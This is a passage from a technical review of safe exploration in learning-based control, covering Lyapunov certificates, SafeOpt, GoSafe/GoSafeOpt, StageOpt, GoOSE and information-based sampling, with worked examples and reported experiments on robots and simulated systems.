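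These results are the best evidence that shape was a major obstacle. But the program simulated states outside the certified set with the true dynamics, which a cautious agent doesn't know. Richards and colleagues suggest using the mean prediction of a Gaussian process instead. Wrong labels would then slow growth without making it unsafe, as long as the final check uses valid confidence bounds. No one has tested how close the certified share would get to 1 with predicted dynamics.

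With this method, the certified region can also shrink from one round to the next, and training can get stuck before the certified region matches the true one. This tends to happen near the target, where v is almost flat and small errors in its shape can make it rise. Richards and colleagues counter this by giving states near the target extra weight in training. With a fixed controller, an agent could also keep every region it certified with earlier functions, because a new function does not invalidate an old certificate.

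A learned function still needs a check that covers all states. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) combines a quadratic function with a neural network and verifies the result with an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove logical and arithmetic statements. Such a proof can cover a continuous region without a grid margin. But the solver needs the dynamics as equations, so an agent with only noisy measurements would first have to express its uncertainty in such equations.

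### Smaller cells where the margin is tight

A uniform grid wastes most of its points. In the example with u = −0.1x, a point at distance x from the target passes if its cell's radius is below about 0.045x². Cells near the edge can therefore be more than 40 times as wide as those at x = 0.15. To certify the region farther than 0.15 from the target, a uniform grid needs about 850 points, while a grid with the widest permitted cells needs about 125. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggested such an adaptive grid as the way to handle higher dimensions but did not build one.

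*Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025) divides the state space into triangles, which it refines during the search, and uses a Lyapunov function that is linear on each one. The system's velocity is measured at chosen states, and a known Lipschitz constant M limits how quickly it can change between states. A measured velocity f is informative only within a distance of ‖f‖/M, because farther away the velocity could be zero. Velocities are small near the target, so measurements there have to be closer together.

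In an earlier test on a damped pendulum, the method failed to certify a diagonal strip through the middle of the region. Khattabi and colleagues suspect that the large velocities in the corners dominated the optimization. They keep the outer certificate, which shows that every trajectory enters the uncertified middle, and construct a second Lyapunov function there with smaller triangles. They repeat this until the uncertified part lies inside a small neighbourhood of the target that they assume to be safe. The process took five rounds for the pendulum when they used the true model to choose the first triangles and six when they did not.

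This approach no longer needs a single function that works everywhere, so a failure near the target doesn't invalidate the outer certificate. But each inner level set must cover the whole part that the previous one left uncertified. Otherwise, the program has to repeat the round with more data and smaller triangles.

Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction*, report coverage figures, which are rare. Their program calculates the range of velocities consistent with the data at each corner of each triangle. It then looks for a function that falls for every velocity in that range, and adds measurements at the corners where it can't find one.

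| System | Measurements | Computing time | Share of the true region certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 147 | 472 seconds | 49.81% |
| Van der Pol oscillator, time reversed | 370 | 937 seconds | 45.53% |

For the pendulum, the function passed the test at every corner outside the small exempted area around the target, yet the certified region was only half the size of the true one. The likely cause is that the certified set had to be a level set that fitted entirely inside the square under study, since failing states can't explain the loss. For the oscillator, some corners outside the certified region still failed.

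Both examples have only two dimensions, and the program could take measurements anywhere in the square, including places that a cautious agent would have to avoid. The certificates may also have gaps. Ideally, the triangles would follow the pieces into which the data divide the state space, but the experiments relax this condition, so a test at the corners could miss greater uncertainty inside a triangle. Khattabi and colleagues add that a higher M requires more data. If M is too low, the ranges allowed by different measurements may not overlap, which would show the user that the assumption is wrong.

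*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists the need for an initial safe policy or set as a practical bottleneck of this approach, along with the caution that Lipschitz bounds, grids and uncertainty estimates introduce. Learned functions and adaptive cells reduce some of that caution, but they don't remove the need for an initial safe policy or set.

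### Certifying a region without level sets

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) does not use a Lyapunov function. Its model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a collection of states and actions in which every state meets the constraint and every possible next state also belongs to the zone. The system can therefore stay in the zone without having to approach a target. The zone can have any shape, and a state that violates the constraint excludes only itself and the actions that might lead to it, directly or later.

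Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone for the current model and using data from that zone to make the model as precise as possible. They prove that the zone never shrinks and that the process ends in an equilibrium, where the zone can't grow without a better model and no data from inside the zone can improve the model. They also prove that a zone can grow beyond its current maximum only if data from inside it provide information about the dynamics outside. In simulations of classic control tasks, their practical version reached an equilibrium within a few iterations and violated no constraints.

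The 2016 and 2017 papers by Berkenkamp and colleagues establish how large a region an agent can ultimately reach for a given Lyapunov function and grid. Yang and colleagues note that these papers and other earlier work leave the general question open. Their own, more general answer assumes deterministic dynamics and an initial model whose sets always contain the true next state. Finding the most precise model is equivalent to an NP-hard problem, so the practical algorithm only approximates it and may stop before it reaches the true equilibrium.

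## Why separate safe regions stay out of reach

A Lyapunov certificate covers one connected region around one target. SafeOpt doesn't restrict the shape of its certified set, but the Lipschitz rule it uses to certify new settings still stops the set from spreading across unsafe settings to another safe region.

### Why the Lipschitz rule cannot cross a gap

Suppose a certified setting x certifies a new setting x′, so that l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Every setting on the straight line between them is closer to x than x′ is, so it passes the same test. If the lower bound and L are correct, the whole line is safe. The same is true of every earlier step back to the seed, so a chain of safe lines links each certified setting to the seed. No such chain can cross an unsafe gap, so the agent can never certify anything on the far side.

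This holds however narrow the gap is. A finer grid, a smaller tolerance ε or the exact value of L would not help. Nor would more data, because SafeOpt can discover the best safe setting in a later round only if it could already have discovered it from the seed, as Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) state formally in *GoSafeOpt*.

SafeOpt-MC allows a small exception when an agent has several constraints, because it may certify each constraint from a different setting. Let L be 1, and let A and B be certified settings a distance of 1 apart. A has a margin of 0.6 on the first constraint and 0 on the second, and B has the reverse. The midpoint is 0.5 from both, so the agent can certify the first constraint there from A and the second from B. But the second constraint may fail a fifth of the way from A to B, and the first may fail a fifth of the way from B to A. If A and B are connected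 only by a detour, the midpoint can be a safe island that the agent still certifies. Such an island must be within reach of at least two certified settings, so the agent still can't certify distant regions this way.

### Whether a Gaussian process can see across

The versions of SafeOpt that don't use L certify each setting from its own lower bound. They don't need the settings in between to be safe, so they could in principle cross a gap.

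Whether they can depends on correlation. The earlier condition for a first step from one noise-free measurement y also gives the correlation c that a setting must have with the measured one:

c ≥ β / √(β² + y²)

With β = 2, the correlation must be at least 0.89 for y = 1 and 0.71 for y = 2. If β is large enough for the safety proofs to hold, y can't exceed β, so the required correlation never falls below 0.71. Correlation falls with distance under an ordinary kernel, so a single measurement that certified the far side would also certify the unsafe gap, which can't happen if the bounds are correct.

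Several measurements together also reveal the slope and curvature of the constraint, but for the quadrotor's Matérn kernel in one dimension, we can show that they still can't certify a separate region across a gap if they all lie on the same side of it. Beyond the last measurement, the prediction depends only on what we can infer from the data about the constraint's value and slope at that point. If we multiply the lower bound by exp(√3 r), where r is the distance from that measurement in lengthscales, the mean becomes a straight line and the uncertainty term a convex curve. Their difference is concave, so if it starts above zero and then falls below, it stays below. The certified settings beyond the last measurement therefore form one unbroken stretch.

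The squared exponential kernel, by contrast, assumes a function so smooth that knowing it exactly on any short interval determines it everywhere. An agent with perfect measurements could extrapolate across any gap, but the precision required is unrealistic. If the agent knew the constraint's value and first six derivatives at the seed exactly, the standard deviation two lengthscales away would be 0.33, and with β = 2 it could certify a predicted value of 0.67 there. But if it estimated the sixth derivative from seven measurements spaced a fifth of a lengthscale apart, each with a noise level of 0.01, the error would be about 4,700, while the derivative itself is typically around 100.

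Other kernels can carry information farther. Under a periodic kernel, settings a full period apart have a correlation of 1, so a good result at one certifies the other, even if the settings between them are unsafe. But the engineer must be sure that the constraint repeats. If the parameter is an angle, settings a full turn apart are the same setting, so crossing the gap gains nothing. A prior mean taken from a simulation can also certify a distant region if it puts that region more than β standard deviations above the threshold, in which case the engineer has in effect supplied a second seed.

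### Definitions that allow a jump

Two recent theories define the reachable set without requiring its parts to touch. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, use the irreducible uncertainty η(x; S), the standard deviation that would remain at x if the agent knew the constraint perfectly on the certified set S. A setting joins the reachable set if

g(x) ≥ β (η(x; S) + ε)

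A setting can qualify anywhere, provided S is informative enough about it. But far from S, under an ordinary kernel, η returns to its prior value of 1, and the constraint would have to exceed β for the setting to qualify. The constraint can't exceed β if the multiplier is valid, so no distant region can qualify.

Hübotter and colleagues report that, in an additional experiment, their sampling rule, ITL, can "jump past local barriers", which SafeOpt can't do. By their definition, such a jump works only where the kernel still correlates points beyond the barrier with the data. The certificate there then depends entirely on the kernel being right about a region the agent has never measured.

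The definition by Bottero and colleagues, under which every well-calibrated Gaussian process must agree on a setting, doesn't require connection either. They accept that an agent generally can't find the global optimum without trying unsafe settings, and the experiments described here don't test a jump between separate safe regions. In the one-dimensional test, the agent has to get through a narrow safe passage. In the four- and six-dimensional tests, the function never falls below 0.2, so every setting is safe with a threshold of zero.

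One comparison shows that cautious agents miss good settings. On 50 random two-dimensional functions that served as both goal and constraint, an unconstrained search found higher values than the best value cautious agents could reach. Since goal and constraint were the same, these better settings were also safe. The comparison doesn't show whether each of them was in a separate region or in a part of the same region that was too close to the threshold to certify.

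### How common gaps are

Gaps can appear in very simple control problems. Consider a system with a single feedback gain k whose motion follows the equation

s³ + (1 + k)s² + (1 + k)s + (5k − 1) = 0

The system settles if every coefficient is positive and (1 + k)² is greater than 5k − 1. The second condition is the same as (k − 1)(k − 2) > 0. The safe gains are therefore between 0.2 and 1 or above 2. An agent whose seed is 0.5 will never certify a gain of 3 using the Lipschitz rule, although both are safe.

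In a more realistic task, Sukhija and colleagues found two safe regions separated by a gap. They simulated a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target position quickly without large velocities or motor commands. An impedance controller made the arm respond to displacement like a damped spring, and the agent tuned two parameters that balanced accurate tracking against small commands. The researchers found both regions with a grid search over all settings, which they could run because failures in simulation do no damage.

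In 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt stayed in the region that contained its seed and hardly improved on the initial controller. The seed already contained a nearly optimal setting for that region, so there was little to gain without crossing to another safe region. The grid search classified settings as safe only to an accuracy of 0.1, so a very thin connection between the regions may exist, but an agent with the same tolerance couldn't have used it.

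Missing a separate safe region does not always mean losing much performance. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) found a second safe region on a real Furuta pendulum, but its best controller was only slightly better than the best one in the first. Nobody has surveyed how often gaps between safe regions occur in practice or how much they typically reduce performance. They are hard to detect on real machines because mapping them would require unsafe trials.

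### GoSafe: interrupting a trial in time

SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event in which the agent chooses a setting and learns afterwards whether it was safe. But a robot moves through many states during a trial, and most failures develop over time. If somebody can watch the robot and take over before it fails, the agent can try a setting without knowing that it is safe. GoSafe uses this to search beyond the gap between safe regions.

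The method requires a record of which controller can rescue the robot from which state. GoSafe therefore certifies pairs (a, x), where a is a setting of the controller and x is the state in which the trial starts. A pair is safe if the robot never violates a constraint when it starts from x under a. The Lipschitz rule now has one constant for distances between settings and another for distances between states. The search has three stages:

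1. The agent runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it can neither enlarge the certified set nor improve on the best setting.
2. It varies the starting state as well as the setting and certifies as many pairs as it can. Each pair provides a backup policy for one state.
3. It tries settings from anywhere in the parameter space, starting from a certified state. If the robot reaches the border of the states that have a backup policy, the agent switches to the backup for that state.

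If a trial in the third stage ends without an interruption, the setting is safe and becomes a new seed. The agent then returns to the first stage and explores the region around it. An interruption shows only that the robot was about to leave the states with a known backup, so the setting may still be safe. The agent keeps a list of interrupted settings and may try them again once it has backups for more states.

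The second stage can sometimes connect two separate safe regions on its own. Some gains may let a pendulum fall if it starts with a large tilt but hold it if it starts almost upright. The agent can then start the pendulum nearly upright, certify those gains, continue to the gains on the other side, and extend their certificates back to the normal tilt. The two regions are separate for the normal starting state but connected in the larger space of pairs of gains and starting states. The agent must be able to choose the system's starting state to do this.

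Baumann and colleagues prove that all trials are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, under the usual assumptions about the norm, the noise and the Lipschitz constants. They also prove that GoSafe finds the best safe setting to accuracy ε if the robot's path under that setting never touches the border of the largest set of states for which the agent can learn backups. If the best controller briefly takes the robot through states with no known backup, GoSafe will interrupt it every time.

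In the pendulum experiment, the agent tuned two gains, and both the arm and the pole had to stay within 90 degrees of their target positions. The first stage took 20 trials and the second took 100. In the third stage, the agent interrupted most trials early before it found the second region. The pole never fell. Expected improvement with constraints, a standard method that allows violations, found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. That method used a lengthscale ten times as long, which also made it faster, so safety doesn't explain all of the extra trials.

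### GoSafeOpt: backups from ordinary trials

GoSafe's second stage becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. With 20 values for each of six state variables, its grid would contain 64 million states, and each state can be paired with every setting. Sukhija and colleagues already consider anything above three dimensions difficult.

Their successor, GoSafeOpt, skips the exploration of states and collects backup policies during SafeOpt's normal trials. Because the robot's next movement depends only on its current state and controller, if a trial under setting a was safe from start to finish, a is also safe from every state along the way. The agent can store each measured state together with a as a backup, without extra trials and regardless of how many dimensions the state has.

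During a global trial, the agent compares the current state x with the stored pairs. It lets the trial continue only if some pair (aₛ, xₛ) satisfies, for every constraint i,

lᵢ(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ)

Here lᵢ(aₛ) is the lower bound for the backup setting, Lₓ limits how fast safety can change with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move before the next measurement. If no pair qualifies, the agent switches to the backup with the largest guaranteed margin. The switch comes early enough because some backup satisfied the condition at the previous check and the robot has moved by at most Ξ since then, so that backup still has a margin of at least zero.

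For example, suppose the lower bound is 0.6, Lₓ is 2 and Ξ is 0.1. The robot may then move up to 0.2 away from the stored state. If slower measurements raise Ξ to 0.3, that distance drops to zero, and the robot has to interrupt almost every trial. Overestimating Lₓ also shortens the distance, so the search through states is limited by the same caution that slowed SafeOpt's growth through settings.

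The global search can jump to any setting, but the robot has to stay close to states it has already visited safely. This approach suits tasks such as following a fixed path, where very different gains can produce similar movements. It works less well when a better controller would move the robot in a completely new way.

A setting that completes a global trial enters the certified set with a lower bound of zero, so at first it certifies no neighbours. SafeOpt's normal rules then enlarge the new region as measurements raise the bound. GoSafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best safe setting to accuracy ε is conditional too, because it requires the certified set to contain, at some point, settings from which SafeOpt's rules could reach that optimum. The theorem does not guarantee that a global trial will provide such a starting point, although Sukhija and colleagues give additional conditions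 under which it will.

### Results on the robot arm

In the simulated task with two separate regions, GoSafeOpt crossed the gap and came within 0.007 of the best value from the grid search. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The violations happened during GoSafeOpt's normal SafeOpt steps, not during global trials. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region. The crossing is the clearest evidence that the method works, because the grid search independently shows both the gap and the optimum.

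They ran two further tests on path following:

| Task | Parameters | Runs | Trials per run | Result of GoSafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm | 4 | 20 | 200 | Considerably better than SafeOptSwarm, no violations |
| Real arm near a wall | 3 | 3 | 50 | Considerably better than SafeOptSwarm, no violations |

SafeOptSwarm is a version of SafeOpt for larger parameter spaces. In the simulated task, expected improvement with constraints performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

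On the real arm, each parameter scaled the manufacturer's stiffness for one direction by a factor between 0 and 1.2. The seed set all three factors to 0.6. GoSafeOpt chose 1.2 for two of them, which made the arm follow its path more accurately than it did with the manufacturer's values. When a global trial brought the arm too close to the wall, a backup policy moved it away.

Sukhija and colleagues could not prove that the hardware task has separate safe regions. GoSafeOpt's gain may have come from jumping ahead within one region that SafeOptSwarm would eventually have explored. They mention this as another advantage and suggest starting global trials before local exploration has finished. However, the experiment supports the claim that GoSafeOpt is safe and fast more than the claim that it crosses gaps between safe regions.

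The experiments also relied on a simulator to choose the kernel, the multiplier β and the distances at which a backup takes over. Sukhija and colleagues then adjusted most of these values in safe trials on the real arm. They suggest that the method could also be used on legged robots, and Daniel Widmer and colleagues have since applied it to one.

### Where backup policies do not help

The approach works only if danger develops slowly enough for the agent to see it and respond. A doctor can't take back a dose after noticing a bad reaction, and a recommendation system can't withdraw a film that the viewer has already watched. SafeOpt's assumption that a trial is a single event holds for such tasks.

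The constraint must also concern the state at each moment, such as the distance to a wall. Sukhija and colleagues exclude constraints on a total over the trial, such as a limit on the wear on a joint. The original controller may have caused most of the permitted wear before the switch, and the backup will add more, so the total could exceed the limit even if each part of the trial stays below it.

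Backup policies also cannot carry a machine across unsafe states. GoSafe jumps between controller settings, but the robot itself stays in safe states throughout. A rover on a plateau surrounded by cliffs would have to drive over the cliffs to reach the next plateau, and no change of controller makes that safe.

Finding the second region can also take a long time. GoSafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting outside the certified set, and that setting is no more likely than others to be safe. If the other region covers a tenth of the range of each parameter, it makes up 1% of the space with two parameters and 0.01% with four. Random search would take on the order of 100 trials to find it in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Spreading the trials out systematically would take somewhat fewer, but the number would still grow rapidly with each extra parameter.

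### Several seeds and data from related tasks

If an engineer knows a safe setting in each region, the agent can start from all of them. In the example with one feedback gain, seeds at 0.5 and 3 would let SafeOpt explore both safe ranges. The connectedness proof still applies, but a chain of safe lines connects each certified setting to one of the seeds.

Supplying extra seeds is the simplest remedy, and it needs no monitoring during the trial. The seeds can come from a simulator, but if it is inaccurate in a distant region, the first real trial there may end in a crash. If trials can be interrupted, it would be safer to treat each simulated seed as a candidate for a global trial with a backup policy ready. This would also shorten GoSafeOpt's search, because the agent would start with settings that have some chance of being safe.

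Data from a related task can provide the missing certificate without a second seed. Li and colleagues call this approach global safe sequential learning. The data could come from an older machine, or from a simulation in which violations do no harm, so they can cover both sides of the gap. A joint Gaussian process then models the two tasks as correlated functions.

The earlier formula shows how strong the correlation has to be. Suppose that the agent knows the related task perfectly and that the correlation between the two tasks at any setting is ρ. Before it has any data from the new machine, it can certify a setting with value y in the related task if

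ρ ≥ β / √(β² + y²)

With β = 2 and ρ = 0.8, y must be at least 1.5 prior standard deviations above the threshold. At ρ = 0.95, about 0.66 is enough. The agent can therefore certify the middle of a distant safe region first, then measure there and expand outwards as usual.

ρ is hard to know because the agent can compare the tasks only where it has measured both, which at the start means around the original seed. Two machines may respond almost identically to low gains but quite differently to high ones, for example because one has a looser joint. An estimate of ρ from the first region would then be too high for the second, and the agent would discover the error only by trying an unsafe setting. The radio-network study made a similar assumption in using results from another antenna.

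## Spending samples on the boundary instead of the goal

A certified safe set can grow steadily without bringing the agent much closer to a good setting. SafeOpt measures expanders even if the settings they could certify have little chance of performing well. For example, if the best controller almost certainly has high gains, the agent will still measure the low-gain border of the safe set whenever the confidence intervals there are widest.

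The waste increases with the number of parameters. Suppose each measurement certifies everything within a distance r, and the best setting lies 10r from the seed with nothing unsafe in between. An agent that heads straight for it needs 10 measurements. An agent that expands equally in all directions has to certify a ball of radius 10r, which takes at least 100 measurements with two parameters and 10,000 with four.

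### Expanding first and optimizing afterwards

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, an algorithm that splits the search into two stages. In the first stage, it certifies settings by SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule and always measures the most uncertain expander. In the second, it tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound on performance. Safe-UCB used this second rule from the start and sometimes got stuck, whereas StageOpt applies it only after the certified region has grown.

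StageOpt makes better use of the trials inside the region, but performance plays no part in its first stage. If the best setting is already in the certified set, the agent doesn't act on it until it has finished exploring the boundary.

The algorithm also needs a rule for ending the first stage. In theory, the stage ends when the intervals at all expanders are narrower than the tolerance ε. In their simulations, Sui and colleagues ended it once the safe region had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. The 10-trial rule is practical but can end the stage during a normal pause in growth.

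The experiments compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 by 25 grid, with one or three safety functions. For each of 30 combinations of functions, both algorithms started from 10 different seeds and ran for 100 trials. Their safe regions grew similarly over the first 40 trials. After that, StageOpt's region grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found good settings sooner. With a single safety function, the difference was small. The safety functions varied only a tenth as much as performance did, which may have put SafeOpt at a disadvantage.

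A clinical test shows how many samples full expansion can take. StageOpt searched for spinal cord stimulation patterns that improved the grip of a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), using an implant with 32 electrodes. The trial took 10 weeks and 564 stimulations. The physicians were confident that StageOpt had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 stimulations, and its patterns clearly beat the physicians' best choice after about 400. It never tried an unsafe pattern. The trial had only one patient and no competing algorithm, so we can't tell how many of the first 400 stimulations a more direct search would have saved.

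### How GoOSE decides what to measure

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) uses the goal to decide where the safe region should grow. Its algorithm, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), can be added to any optimizer that doesn't account for safety. The optimizer suggests what to try, and GoOSE determines whether it is safe.

GoOSE maintains a certified set and an optimistic set. To compute the optimistic set, it applies the Lipschitz rule to the upper bounds and subtracts ε, because it can learn the constraint only to that accuracy. For agents that move between states, both sets also include SafeMDP's conditions on reaching a state and returning from it. The search then works as follows:

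1. The optimizer proposes a point from the optimistic set.
2. If the point is certified, the agent tries it and passes the result to the optimizer, which makes its next proposal.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified points of the optimistic set by how useful they would be for reaching the proposal. The user chooses the ranking rule. One option is the cost of the cheapest path from each point to the proposal through the optimistic set.
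4. It looks for the highest-ranked points that a single certified point could still certify if its true value equalled its upper bound. Among the certified points that could do this and whose intervals are still wider than ε, it measures the most uncertain.
5. It recomputes both sets. If the proposal is now certified, the agent tries it. If the proposal has dropped out of the optimistic set, the optimizer has to suggest another point. Otherwise GoOSE goes back to step 3.

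For example, suppose the settings are whole numbers on a line, L is 1, ε is 0.1 and the threshold is 0. The seed is 0, and the optimizer proposes 3. GoOSE measures 0 until its lower bound reaches 1.0, which certifies both 1 and −1. It then measures 1, because −1 is farther from 3. Once the lower bound at 1 reaches 1.0, GoOSE can measure 2, and if the lower bound there also reaches 1.0, it can measure 3. SafeOpt would probably have spent trials on −1 and −2 as well.

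If the true value at 2 is only 0.8, its upper bound will eventually fall below 1.1. Setting 3 then drops out of the optimistic set if no other certified setting has an upper bound high enough to keep it in. The optimizer has to choose something else, even though 3 may well be safe.

GoOSE can also certify more points from the data it already has. Suppose that m points form a chain, and that the lower bound at each point is high enough to certify the next. SafeMDP extends its set by one step per iteration, so it takes m − 1 iterations to certify the chain. With 50 points, that is 49 iterations, each with a new measurement. GoOSE needs only one iteration because it repeats the expansion until the set stops changing. Repeating the expansion doesn't depend on the goal, and SafeMDP could do it too.

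Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GoOSE visits only safe points, whatever ranking rule the user chooses. In the worst case, it still has to explore the whole safely reachable set, but only if the optimizer keeps proposing points that require this. They also show that a deterministic optimizer tries the same points it would have tried if it had been given the set of allowed points from the start. Its guarantees for a known domain therefore carry over, apart from the extra safety measurements.

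### GoOSE on test functions and on Mars

In the first experiments, the same random function was both the goal and the constraint. The optimizer was GP-UCB, which proposes the point with the highest upper bound on performance. GoOSE converged faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 functions of one parameter and on 10 functions of two. Its advantage was larger with two parameters, where the region has more boundary that is irrelevant to the goal.

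The next task was to find a safe path from a start to a goal on a square map. Turchetta and colleagues generated 800 maps with sides of 20 to 90 squares and counted the measurements each method needed to find its first path. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many as GoOSE. The researchers also tested SEO, a 2018 method by Wachi and colleagues that plans safe routes for a given cost but isn't guaranteed to find a path if one exists.

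The final test used 64 start-goal pairs on maps of 16 places on Mars. The maps were 100 to 150 squares on a side, and each square was 10 metres across. The slope limits were the same as in the SafeMDP experiment. The table gives each method's geometric mean relative to SafeMDP.

| Method | Measurements before the first path | Cost of the exploration route | Computing time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
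| SafeMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE is the better choice if measurements or computing time are scarce. But its exploration cost was about 18 times SEO's because its ranking rule was designed to save measurements, so a rover that uses most of its energy for driving would do better with SEO. Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving a lower rank to places far from the rover's current position, but do not report testing this.

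The comparison is good evidence that a goal helps, since SafeMDP cannot use one. However, on both kinds of map, a move was exactly as safe as its reverse, so the rover could always return the way it came. Neither kind had one-way drops like the crater that made the return condition so important for SafeMDP. The rover also had prior information on Mars, because the program fitted the kernel to 1,000 random measurements from each map. Satellite images could supply such data in a real mission. All the experiments fixed β at 3 and certified points directly from the Gaussian process, so they do not test the theorem's bounds.

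### When the optimizer proposes a poor target

GoOSE's efficiency depends on the settings the optimizer proposes. Early in a run, the optimizer has little data on distant settings, and GP-UCB favours uncertain ones, so it may propose a setting that is both distant and bad. Hübotter and colleagues point out that GoOSE can then get stuck for a long time. A distant setting usually stays in the optimistic set because nothing rules it out, so GoOSE may keep measuring until every interval in its seed has shrunk to ε.

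That can take many trials. If β is 3 and both the noise level and ε are 0.1, shrinking the interval at a single setting to a width of 0.1 takes about 36 measurements there, or fewer if nearby measurements are informative. Meanwhile, the data may already show that the proposal is bad, but GoOSE doesn't request another until it has determined whether the first is safe. In tasks like the quadrotor flights, where every trial also measures performance, an engineer could let the optimizer revise its proposal after each trial.

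In the experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, GoOSE did poorly on two of three tasks and was not always faster than SafeOpt. But their version of GoOSE certified settings with a Lipschitz constant, while the original GoOSE experiments used the Gaussian process directly. Slow certification, and not only bad targets, may therefore have contributed to the poor results.

### Choosing the most informative measurement

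SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE each measure the most uncertain point on a list of candidates. Measuring a very uncertain point can still reveal little about its uncertified neighbours, for example because measurements there are noisy. Bottero and colleagues therefore calculate how much a measurement at a certified point x would reveal about whether another point z is safe.

They start from the entropy of the yes-or-no question "is z safe?", which is highest when both answers are equally likely. If μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the constraint at z, and the threshold is 0, this entropy is approximately

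H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−(μ/σ)² / (π ln 2))

It is largest at μ = 0, where it equals ln 2. It falls to 16% of that value when the mean is two standard deviations from the threshold, and to less than 2% at three. The rule therefore gives little weight to points whose safety is practically settled.

The value of measuring x is the expected drop in H(z), for whichever z gives the largest drop. If μ = 0 at z, the share of the entropy that the measurement removes is

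1 − √[ (s² + σₓ²(1 − ρ²)) / (s² + σₓ²(1 − 0.08ρ²)) ]

where s² is the noise variance, σₓ is the posterior standard deviation at x and ρ is the correlation between the constraint's values at x and z. With ρ = 0.9, a noise-free measurement removes 55% of the entropy. If the noise variance equals σₓ², it removes only 22%. SafeOpt would treat the two measurements as equally attractive, because the confidence interval at x is the same in both cases.

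This rule, called ISE, only expands the region. The full algorithm, ISE-BO, also uses max-value entropy search to calculate how much a measurement would reveal about the best performance value in the region. It then takes the measurement with the highest score on either criterion. Both scores measure information, so they are comparable, although Bottero and colleagues say the comparison works best when performance and safety have the same scale.

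Experiments with ISE-BO show why expansion needs its own score. On 50 random functions of two parameters, max-value entropy search confined to the certified set did about as well as ISE-BO when one function served as both goal and constraint, because the border was often a promising place for the optimum too. When the goal and constraint were independent, the confined search did very badly because nothing in its score favored measuring the border.

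ISE-BO was no better than SafeOpt on these functions or on a simulated Furuta pendulum. It had a clear advantage in the tests with four and six parameters, where one half of the domain was noisier than the other. SafeOpt-style methods sampled both halves about equally often, and the noise kept them in a smaller area around the seed. Every setting in these tests was safe, so the area was smaller only because of where the methods measured.

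ISE-BO still doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant border, because its expansion score ignores performance. Hübotter and colleagues address this with a set of targets, which contains every setting that could still turn out to be both safe and the best:

A = { x in Ŝ : u(x) ≥ max l(x′) over all x′ in S }

Here S is the certified set, Ŝ is the optimistic set, and u and l are the upper and lower bounds on performance. The target set A extends SafeOpt's list of potential maximizers to uncertified settings. The agent may measure only in S, but it chooses the measurement it expects to be most informative about A. The ITL rule minimizes the expected entropy over the targets, and the VTL rule minimizes the sum of their variances.

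If the best certified setting has a performance of at least 1.0, an uncertified region where performance can't exceed 0.8 drops out of A, and the agent stops using measurements to certify it. The rule can also take into account what a measurement reveals about targets several steps away, whereas SafeOpt considers only settings that it could certify in a single step.

The set A is often very large. If the prior mean is 0, the prior standard deviation is 1 and β = 2, the upper bound on performance far from the data is 2. Every distant setting that might be safe then remains a target as long as no certified setting has a lower bound above 2. Hübotter and colleagues indeed found that ITL expanded the region about as evenly as SafeOpt in one task. They also tried a greedier version that weights each target by its probability of being the safe optimum, estimated by drawing plausible functions from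 the Gaussian process and finding the best safe setting of each.

They compared the methods on three tasks:

- In a one-parameter problem, the agent had to expand its region a long way to find the optimum.
- In a two-parameter problem, the safe region was a round island, and the best view of a coral reef was in its north-east.
- In a simulated quadcopter task, the agent tuned four gains while the vehicle had to stay at least half a metre above the ground.

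ITL and VTL did at least as well as SafeOpt and ISE on all three tasks, and VTL usually did slightly better than ITL. ISE-BO did not beat ITL or VTL on any task and did badly on the first. GoOSE failed on the first and third. In the quadcopter task, ITL and VTL never violated the constraint, while a standard method that allows violations averaged 1.6 violations in its first 50 trials.

These results favour target-based sampling, but Hübotter and colleagues chose the first two tasks to show weaknesses of earlier methods. Bottero and colleagues did not test GoOSE, so the evidence that information-based rules beat it comes only from these three tasks and one version of GoOSE.

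### Vehicles and learned policies

The methods so far choose from a finite list or a few continuous parameters. A car can't jump from one measurement to the next because its motion has to follow the laws of physics. SageMPC, by Prajapat and colleagues, therefore uses model predictive control, which plans a short trajectory, carries out the first part and then plans again. It assumes a known model of the vehicle's motion and an unknown constraint, such as the position of obstacles. Like GoOSE, it directs exploration towards a goal, and frequent replanning lets it use new measurements before it completes a trajectory. Prajapat and colleagues prove that SageMPC is safe with high probability and explores sufficiently in finite time, and they demonstrate it on a simulated car in unknown environments.

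Reinforcement learning is harder because the agent must learn a whole policy, often a neural network with far too many parameters to cover with a grid. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a learned model of the dynamics that also estimates its own uncertainty. The agent starts with at least one safe policy, and each episode (one complete run of the task) provides data for the model.

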